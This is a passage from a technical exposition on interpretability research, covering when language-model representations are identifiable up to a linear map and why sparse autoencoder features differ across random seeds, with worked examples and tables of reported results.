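L can be invertible only if there are at least d + 1 tokens and their vectors vary in all d dimensions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates, so it probably meets the condition. A classifier with ten classes and hundreds of coordinates can't meet it.

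### Two models that agree about four words

Suppose a tiny vocabulary has four words, and two models use the vectors below.

| Context | Likeliest next word | Context vector, model 1 | Context vector, model 2 | Word vector, model 1 | Word vector, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The exam was quite" | easy | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "Of all the exams, this was the" | easiest | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
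| "She won again, she is so" | lucky | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| "Of all the winners, she was the" | luckiest | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

For the last context, both models give "luckiest" a score of 4, "easiest" and "lucky" a score of 2, and "easy" a score of 0. Their scores also match for the other contexts, and the most likely word always has a probability of 78%. But only some properties of the vectors are the same in both models.

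| Property | Model 1 | Model 2 | Same in every equivalent model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of coordinates reveals the topic, luck or ease | Yes, the first coordinate | Yes, the first minus the second | Yes, though the weights change |
| "Easiest" minus "easy" is parallel to "luckiest" minus "lucky" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine between the contexts for "luckiest" and "easiest" | 0 | 0.45 | No |
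| Cosine between the contexts for "luckiest" and "lucky" | 0 | −0.45 | No |
| What the first coordinate tracks | The topic | The topic and the superlative form together | No |

Models 1 and 2 make identical predictions. In model 2, the context for "luckiest" seems more closely related to the one for "easiest" than to the one for "lucky", but in model 1 it doesn't. Similarly, someone looking at single neurons would find one for luck in model 1 but not in model 2.

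### What "the direction" of a concept could mean

Researchers often describe a concept as a direction in a model's activations. "Direction" can mean the weights that best detect the concept, or the change in the context vector when the concept changes. In model 1, these are the same direction for the superlative form, because the second coordinate detects it and changing "lucky" to "luckiest" adds (0, 2) to the context vector.

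In model 2, the second coordinate still detects the superlative, but moving from "lucky" to "luckiest" adds (2, 2), so the two directions are now 45 degrees apart. If a researcher adds (0, 2) to the context vector for "lucky" because that direction detects superlatives, the result is (0, 1). The model then predicts "easiest", so the intervention has changed the topic as well as the form.

Anyone describing "the direction" of a concept therefore needs to specify which of these they mean. Claims about angles between concepts need more support, because an equivalent model could have the same directions at almost any angle. For example, finding that the directions for truth and politeness are perpendicular in one model doesn't show that the two are unrelated in language. The product of a detecting direction with a change in the context vector is safer to compare, because A leaves it unchanged.

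This doesn't undermine claims about a single trained network. An engineer can test directly whether adding a certain vector makes that network refuse requests, whatever equivalent models do.

### Linear properties that every equivalent model shares

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem in *All or None* to models that fail the diversity condition or have different numbers of coordinates. Suppose context vectors have three coordinates, but the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third coordinate then never affects a prediction, so an equivalent model could replace it with any function of the context, even a nonlinear one. Marconato and colleagues prove that the parts of equivalent models' vectors that affect predictions are still related by an invertible linear map.

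They then ask which linear properties all equivalent models must share. One concerns questions about a text. Take the context "All roads lead to Rome" and append "What is the written language?" The model represents this question linearly if there are a matrix Q and a vector c such that, for every context,

f(context + question) = Q f(context) + c,

at least in the part of the space relevant to the answers. A linear classifier can then work out from the context's vector alone how the model would divide its probability among the possible answers. If the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, either all equivalent models have it or none do.

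Parallel differences have a similar basis in the predictions. "Easiest" minus "easy" is parallel to "luckiest" minus "lucky", within the part that matters, exactly when there is a nonzero constant β such that in every context

log [p(easiest)/p(easy)] = β log [p(luckiest)/p(lucky)].

We could test for parallelism in part of the space using only the model's probabilities. Outside that part, differences that are parallel in one model can fail to be parallel in an equivalent model.

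The theorem doesn't explain why models have linear properties. Marconato and colleagues also point out that researchers observe more regularity than the theorem guarantees. Plots of the leading principal components often show parallel differences, even though large distortions in the idle parts of the vectors would dominate such plots. Either these models meet the diversity condition, or something about training keeps the distortions small.

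### How closely real models match

Roeder and colleagues tested their prediction on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each layer to its leading principal components and then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of coordinates in two models that correlate best. The average correlation is 1 if the models differ only by an invertible linear map. The last hidden layer matched much better across models than three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. In separate experiments with small image networks, the match improved with more data and more hidden units.

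Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, an openly available language model with 160 million parameters. As with masked autoencoders, they measured the errors below as a share of the largest distance between any two vectors.

| Permitted map | Remaining error | Reduction compared with reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the coordinates | 0.219 | – |
| ICA applied to each model separately | 0.202 | 8% |
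| Rotation | 0.150 | 32% |
| Any linear map | 0.131 | 40% |

Most of the improvement comes from rotation, so the runs seem to differ mainly in their choice of axes. ICA recovers only a quarter of what the best rotation achieves, which makes it a weak way to choose axes for this model. (Sparse autoencoders are another way to choose them.)

Nelson and colleagues seem generous in calling the linear match excellent. Its error of 0.131 is 60% of the error from reordering alone. That figure is also relative to the largest distance between vectors, so the error would be larger relative to a typical distance. A linear map left far less error between their masked autoencoders. If the two language model runs made identical predictions and met the diversity condition, the error would be zero.

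Many studies look for concepts in earlier layers, which Roeder and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. Treating the rest of the network as a decoder, we can apply Nelson and colleagues' theorem about decoders that roughly preserve distances, but its bound is as loose here as it was for images.

### Nearly equal predictions with different representations

Real models never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem is useful in practice only if models with nearly equal predictions have nearly linearly related representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee this. The paper measures how close two models' predictions are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(y|x) − log p′(y|x) over contexts and over tokens drawn from the first model.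 Minimising the usual training loss is equivalent to minimising this divergence from the true distribution.

A simplified version of their construction uses four labels around a circle. In the first model, the context vectors for cat, dog, car and ship point east, north, west and south. In the second model, dog and car swap places. Each label's own vector points the same way as its context vectors and has length ρ.

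No linear map takes the first model's context vectors to the second's. The vectors for cat and car add up to zero in the first model, so a linear map would send them to vectors that also add up to zero. In the second model, they add up to (1, 1).

The predictions nevertheless become almost identical as ρ grows. At ρ = 3, both models give the correct label a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence is 0.13. At ρ = 10, the probability is above 99.99% and the divergence is 0.0005. The models still give unlikely labels very different probabilities. For a picture of a cat, the first gives "dog" a probability of about 5 in 100,000 and the second gives it about 2 in a billion. This difference barely affects the KL divergence, which weights each label by its probability. But the derivation of A used the log probabilities of all tokens, including very unlikely ones.

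Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the context vectors never exceeded 0.001. They also prove that if each input in the data has only one label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still have very different representations.

Their alternative, the log-likelihood variance distance, gives unlikely tokens more influence. Let σ(y) be the standard deviation of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) across contexts, and σ′(y) the same quantity for the second model. The main term is the standard deviation across contexts of

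log p(y|x)/σ(y) − log p′(y|x)/σ′(y),

for whichever token makes it largest. The full definition includes the same calculation for the reference token, a version in which contexts and tokens exchange roles, and two small terms that make it a proper distance. Lengthening all the token vectors increases σ(y) in proportion, so it no longer hides the disagreement. In the simulations, this distance stayed at about 1.32 throughout.

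If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of coordinates. A dissimilarity of 0 means that the representations are equivalent, and values near 1 mean that they have almost nothing in common. The bound is therefore useful only when ε is below 1/(2d). That threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates but 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, so the bound guarantees little about real language models.

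To see whether this happens in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten classes and two-dimensional representations. Two runs had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other they lay between the cars and the horses. This resembles the construction, but the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that equally good models can have different representations than that models with nearly equal predictions can. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces some arbitrary choices about which classes are neighbours.

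In a second experiment, they trained up to 20 networks at each of five widths to classify points in a plane. Wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations. Large models may therefore learn more similar representations than they would in the worst case, for reasons that the theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not cover.

### Do large models converge on one representation of the world?

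In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that different models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they measured the overlap between its nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. Better language models overlapped more with vision models.

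They suggest several causes. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised world in which pictures and sentences each determine the underlying event completely. Some contrastive methods learn vectors for which

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

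where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for both, so the two models learn the same products apart from the constant.

Real pictures and sentences don't carry the same information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. Consistent with this, more detailed captions increased the overlap between vision and language models.

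The overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement. With ten neighbours, the two models share 1.6 on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, among 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, chance alone would give an overlap of 10/1,023, or about 0.1 shared neighbours. The agreement is far above chance, but the models still disagree about most neighbours.

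Gröger and colleagues also found that larger models can seem more alike for statistical reasons. Measures that compare all the distances or correlations at once give unrelated vectors higher scores when the vectors have more coordinates. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, which makes a high best match more likely by chance. To correct for both effects, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the best match. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure, centered kernel alignment, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. More capable language models were therefore more similar to vision models in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them.

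Linear identifiability doesn't explain this pattern, because a linear map can change which points are neighbours. It would more naturally explain growing agreement on a measure that linear maps don't affect. But one such measure, based on canonical correlations, also no longer showed a trend after the correction.

Reizinger and colleagues think that identifiability theory can explain part of the convergence. Many training objectives that look different amount to minimising cross-entropy, and under suitable assumptions the optimal solutions agree up to a linear map. The theory doesn't cover initialisation or the course of training, and it can't explain why some networks fail to learn part of the available information. These networks can't all share one representation, so Reizinger and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can hold only for some models. Nielsen and colleagues add that, without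 further assumptions, near-optimal cross-entropy may not guarantee similar representations.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. The modest reading is that models converge on a shared statistical model of what generates their data, and the stronger one is that they recover the structure of reality. Agreement between models supports only the modest reading, because models trained on the same internet text and photographs could also agree by sharing that data's omissions and biases.

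### When prediction recovers the true variables

To connect these vectors with the world, we need an assumption about how the world produces labels or tokens. Zhou and Klindt assume that the true latent variables z determine the probabilities through scores W*z, where W* is a fixed matrix. The world then has the same form as the model, with z in place of the context vector, so we can repeat the earlier derivation with the true process as one of the two models. If the network has at least as many coordinates as the rank of W*, every optimal solution has the form

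h(z) = Az + ν(z).

Here h(z) is the learned vector, and ν(z) is a part that doesn't affect predictions and can be nonlinear. Az doesn't depend on latent variables that never influence the labels.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed form of the probabilities. If they depended on the square of temperature, for example, the network would recover a linear function of the square. The square is still a real fact about the world, but a linear classifier trained to predict temperature might fail.

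When a model has fewer coordinates than the rank of W*, the best solution is generally nonlinear. In simulations where the rank was 8, nonlinear networks with two, four or six coordinates predicted the labels better than linear ones, and with eight or ten coordinates both kinds predicted them almost perfectly. Nobody knows the corresponding rank for human language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would allow a rank of up to 49,999, far above the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, so the favourable case, where the model has at least as many coordinates as the rank, may not apply.

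Even in that case, A mixes the latent variables, and separating them requires further assumptions. One approach assumes exactly as many neurons as latent variables, non-negative activations and a preference for low activity, among other conditions. Each neuron then tracks one variable. Another approach assumes that only a few latent variables are active at a time. In simulations, dictionary learning without labels reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

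Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of such separation in real networks. In GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, neurons with more interpretable responses tended to have closer counterparts in the other models, though the relationship was weaker than among vision models. Linear identifiability alone does not imply this relationship, so training may favour certain axes. But neurons that respond to common, simple patterns might score well on both measures even if those patterns do not match the latent variables.

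## Sparse autoencoders whose features change with the random seed

Language models that make the same predictions can still differ by an invertible linear map in their last hidden layer, so choosing which directions to interpret requires a further assumption. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on the assumption that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This rules out most rotations, because a rotated dictionary would usually need many more directions for each vector. But training the same SAE twice on the same activations with different random seeds produces noticeably different dictionaries.

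### The objective and the hope behind it

For an activation vector x, an SAE's encoder computes a code z, and its decoder uses the code to rebuild x:

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + b′.

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, usually scaled to length 1. There are many more of them than x has coordinates, but the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. A standard SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|,

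where the second term, called an L1 penalty, keeps the code sparse. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. A typical one might use 64 of 16,384 directions for each vector.

SAEs became popular because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. If a model stores each concept as a direction, and any one text involves few concepts, an SAE might separate the concepts that neurons mix together. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the most ambitious version of this hope as listing every feature in a model and then checking, for example, that the model will never lie. The paper points out that such a list presupposes a single correct way to divide the model into features.

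### One point with two codes

Sparsity alone doesn't make a code unique. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and a code may use two of them. Then

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2.

If the three directions stood for French, legal language and French law, one code would describe a text as French and legal, and the other as French and about French law. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same loss for both. An L1 penalty is lower for the second, whose coefficients add up to 2.41 instead of 3, but that isn't evidence that the second describes the text better.

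The classical theory of dictionary learning gives conditions that exclude such cases. If two different codes with k terms each gave the same point, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero. Codes are therefore unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, which is one form of the spark condition. In the example, k = 2 would require four independent directions in a plane, which is impossible. With k = 1, any two of the three directions are independent, so every one-term code is unique. In a model with 768 coordinates and k = 64, the condition requires every set of 128 directions to be independent, which is possible in 768 dimensions.

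Linear independence is enough only if the SAE reconstructs points perfectly. Two unit vectors 5 degrees apart are linearly independent, but swapping one for the other changes the point by only 9% of its length, so an SAE with errors of that size could use either. The theory therefore also requires directions that are active together to be dissimilar.

The dictionary is also unknown, and finding it requires data in which features appear in varied combinations. If features 1 and 2 always appear together, the data determine the plane they span, but many other pairs of directions in that plane would fit the data equally well. If feature 1 also appears with feature 3, the data contain a second plane, and the two planes meet along the direction of feature 1. Thurstone used the same geometry to locate abilities where planes of tests intersect.

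Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer that makes this precise. For a dictionary of m directions, there is a set of

k × C(m, k)²

sparse codes, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from m, that leaves only one possible dictionary. Any two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and reproduce the resulting data exactly with k-term codes must agree up to the order and scale of their directions. For 16 directions with three active, this is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 directions with 64 active, it is more than 10³⁶⁰. Far fewer can suffice in practice, since Song and colleagues recovered a dictionary of the smaller size from 50,000 points, but no dataset contains every combination of thousands of features.

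Language-model activations strain the other conditions as well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, think that highly similar directions are probably unavoidable in large models, because the features themselves are correlated. Some features also imply others. Any text about jazz is about music, for example, so the jazz feature never appears without the music feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an identity that shows what goes wrong. Let p and c be the directions for music and jazz, with coefficients z_p and z_c. For any λ ≥ 0,

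z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + λz_c) p + z_c (c − λp).

The right side uses a different direction for jazz, but both features are active on the same texts as before. If p and c are perpendicular and λ = 2, the old and new jazz directions have a cosine of 0.45. A researcher would conclude that the jazz feature had changed if they compared directions, but not if they compared the texts that activate it.

### How many features come back

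Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They then matched the directions in the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine between paired directions, once for the decoders and once for the encoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

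SAEs with about 32,000 directions shared 42% of their features on a layer of Pythia-160M, while SAEs with about 131,000 directions shared 30% on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight. The shared fraction fell when they made the dictionary larger or allowed more active directions, and rose with longer training.

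Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was 0.10, which is no better than chance, since the closest of 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found this feature.

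Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how reliably each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average share was about 0.75, but few features were close to that average. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable.

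Stable features carried most of the information. Removing them damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, even though the larger unstable group should have had more total activity, since each unstable feature was active about 40% as often as a stable one. The two groups also differed in content. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 could identify a feature's group from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

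The share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off, at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more than the amount of training, as this selection of results on GPT-2 shows.

| Type of SAE | Active directions | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
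| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The standard SAE is very stable but reconstructs the activations less well. JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active directions but has a third as many unstable features, so reconstruction quality alone does not explain the differences in stability.

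Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, and it changed little with more data. A researcher who tracked only reconstruction error could therefore stop training long before the features had stabilized.

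Even at 5 million tokens, 67% of the features had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, although most of the cosines were too low to count as matches. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early, but it may partly reflect shared initial weights. They print three matched pairs from another type of SAE as examples, and in two of them the features have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely unless the two runs began from the same random weights. In one of these pairs, the feature responds to the word "average" in one SAE and to mathematical formatting in the other.

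Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as data increase, two runs will converge on the same features if four conditions hold: the runs have the same objective, their measured losses converge to the true expected loss, training approaches the best solution, and all the best solutions have the same features. The last condition is identifiability, but seeds can disagree even when it holds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to the many local optima of the SAE loss, where separate runs can get stuck.

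### Why the percentages are not comparable

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Song and colleagues report a fourth figure, 0.80, the average cosine similarity after pairing the directions one to one.

| Source | SAE | Compared with | What is measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 directions | One other seed | Share with the same partner in encoder and decoder, and both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
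| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 directions | 95 other seeds | Average share of runs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 directions | Other seeds, three runs in all | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 directions, 50 million tokens | One SAE trained on 500 million tokens | Same as Paulo and Belrose | 29% |

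When the average cosine is 0.80, the share of features that match can be well above or below 80%. If every cosine were exactly 0.8, all the features would pass a threshold of 0.7. If half of them matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would still be 0.80, but only half would pass. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the average cosine, the share above 0.7 and the share that also passes the encoder test.

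The percentage of features that SAEs trained with different seeds share probably depends more on dictionary size than on whether features must pair one to one. Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same counterpart, and found nearly the same matches when they required separate ones. Larger dictionaries can share a smaller percentage of their features but a larger number of them. For example, if SAEs with 10,000 directions shared 60% and SAEs with 100,000 shared 30%, the number of shared features would rise from 6,000 to 30,000.

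### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency between runs whenever they evaluate an SAE. Without it, they say, other researchers can't reproduce a finding about a particular feature, and thousands of features have to be labelled again after every new run. They accept that single runs are useful for exploration, but want evidence that a feature is stable before anyone bases a claim about causes or safety on it. Barez and colleagues give similar advice, and suggest presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

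In simulations, where the true features are known, Song and colleagues could check whether features that are consistent across seeds are also correct. With 16 true features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, the learned features' average cosine with the true directions was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. The standard SAEs' score may be little better than chance. If sign is ignored, as it is in their score, the best of 16 random directions in eight dimensions typically has a cosine of nearly 0.7 with a given direction, and one-to-one pairing lowers this only somewhat.

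They then changed the size of the dictionary. When it had 160 directions for 80 true features, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because several learned directions could represent the same true feature and each run kept different ones. Runs can therefore disagree even when each one recovers the true features well. When the dictionary had 80 directions for 800 true features, the two averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

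Language models probably resemble the second case, with more concepts than directions and many rare concepts. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. Features with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of two features' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 on average when their cosine similarity was above 0.58, and at 1.7 when it was below 0.11.

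The 0.80 for TopK SAEs is a best case, because Song and colleagues chose each SAE's settings to maximise consistency. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found the reverse. The settings may explain the disagreement, since Song and colleagues' standard SAE had many rarely active features that lowered its average consistency. It is too early to recommend either type for its stability.

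### Changing how the dictionary is learned

Another approach is to restrict where the directions can go. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would be impractical, so they first summarise the data by 32,000 cluster centres, C. The dictionary is

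D = WC + Λ,

where W contains the weights and Λ is a small correction that lets the directions move slightly outside the range of the averages.

On DINOv2, a vision network, the average cosine between runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, and the variance explained stayed at about 89%. Part of this gain may come from the starting point. In the published code, W starts as the identity matrix, so each run's initial dictionary directions are cluster centres, and runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary.

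The stabilised directions are also much more alike. The highest cosine between two directions in the same dictionary was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. Similar directions make codes ambiguous, and they also make high cosines between runs easier to obtain.

A test with known answers provides better evidence. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, and checked whether some feature indicated the presence of each kind of object. Accuracy was about 95% for the archetypal SAEs and 82% for TopK. Each set contained 9 to 20 kinds of object, so always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%. The TopK result is therefore weak, and the improvement is substantial. All of these experiments used vision networks.

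Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the directions from several separately trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the directions that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable features. This shows that a stable dictionary can fit well, though the method requires training several SAEs first.

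In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) change the training algorithm so that it adjusts each feature's bias to control how often the feature is active. They prove that a simplified version recovers all the true features if the data are sparse non-negative mixtures that meet certain conditions. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they report that their algorithm learns more consistent features than TopK.

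### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

These fixes all target the dictionary, but people who use SAEs usually interpret the codes, because the codes show which features are active in a text. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore calls an SAE identifiable only if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to the order and sign of the features.

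They prove that the first does not guarantee the second. For some dictionaries, whenever a continuous encoder produces k-term codes, reconstructs the data within some error ε, and uses every direction at least sometimes, a second continuous encoder reconstructs the data equally well but activates different directions on a non-negligible share of inputs. The earlier three-direction dictionary illustrates the problem, since one encoder could describe points near (2, 1) as French and legal, and another could describe them as French and about French law.

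Their second theorem gives conditions that prevent this. For any code v that uses only directions active in either of two randomly chosen inputs, the dictionary must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖².

This excludes directions that nearly cancel each other out. For two directions with cosine c, the code v = (1, −1) gives ‖Dv‖² = 2 − 2c and ‖v‖² = 2, so δ must be at least c. In the French law example, δ would have to be at least 0.71. The theorem also requires varied combinations of features and varied strengths within each combination. Under these conditions, the differences between runs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. Classical results impose the inequality on every possible combination of directions, which is impossible to check when there are thousands of directions. This theorem imposes it only on combinations that occur, so researchers can estimate how well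 a trained SAE satisfies it.

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative coefficients, because ordinary SAEs often waste two directions on a feature and its opposite. They added a penalty for dictionaries that violate the inequality, and they let the encoder revise its code over five steps.

The last change addresses a weakness of ordinary encoders. Suppose the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the point (2, 1). The scores are 2 for (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and 2.12 for (1, 1)/√2. Keeping the top two gives the reconstruction (3.5, 1.5), which is too large because the two directions overlap and the encoder counts the overlap twice. Further steps can correct for this.

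The table shows the results after each change. The dictionary columns give the average cosine between runs. The code columns give the number of directions active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Dictionary, synthetic data | Codes, synthetic data | Dictionary, Pythia-160M | Codes, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
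| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full method was almost perfectly consistent. TopK did poorly there partly because about half of the true coefficients were negative, and TopK can't represent negative coefficients directly. In a harder simulation with clusters of similar directions, the full method scored 0.932 for the dictionary and 0.873 for the codes.

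On Pythia, the full method had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less consistent than ordinary TopK. Allowing negative coefficients without the other changes gave the most consistent results. With 40 active directions, two runs then shared about 31, compared with 23 for TopK and 22 for the full method. Results on DINOv2 were also mixed. The penalty gave the most consistent codes, and the five-step encoder gave the least consistent.

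Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, since the five-step encoder is powerful enough to reconstruct the activations well. This may be right, but another plausible explanation is that real activations have many good sparse descriptions. A more powerful encoder would then have more of them available, and better reconstruction would not make runs with different seeds learn more similar features. Success on the synthetic data can't rule this out, because that data was built from a single true dictionary.

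### No true features, or features with several dimensions

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses. They compare finding features to dividing things into categories, which can be further divided in many useful ways. Such a decomposition may be enough for some uses of SAEs, such as suggesting hypotheses about text. But in the GPT-2 results, about half the features reappeared in nearly every run, and this share collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones. The stable features must therefore reflect something that GPT-2 learned, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger view that models have no true features.

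Peng and colleagues make the strongest case for true features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K atoms, that the atoms are dissimilar enough, and that all combinations of K atoms occur with varied strengths. They prove that no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K directions each, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K. Suppose someone often sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for the pair. Describing a tree on its own then takes two words, the invented one and another meaning "without the pavement", so the invented word saves little.

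They also prove that a dictionary too small for all the atoms should still recover the most common ones, if training succeeds and the data are varied enough. Larger SAEs should then keep the common features of smaller ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had close matches in every larger SAE, up to size 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%. Principal components are a weak baseline, since those with similar eigenvalues can rotate almost freely.

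This is good evidence that some directions do not depend on the dictionary size or the exact training data. It is weaker evidence that the activations consist entirely of atoms, because the theorem assumes that they do and 30% of the directions in the smaller SAEs did not persist.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that features may fail to recur because some of the model's real units are subspaces, which an SAE has to cover with single directions. Suppose a model represents hue as a position around a circle in a plane. With non-negative coefficients, three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reach every point in the plane using two at a time. Directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees do equally well. Each direction in one set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so two SAEs that learned different sets would share no features by the usual threshold, even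 though both sets span the same plane.

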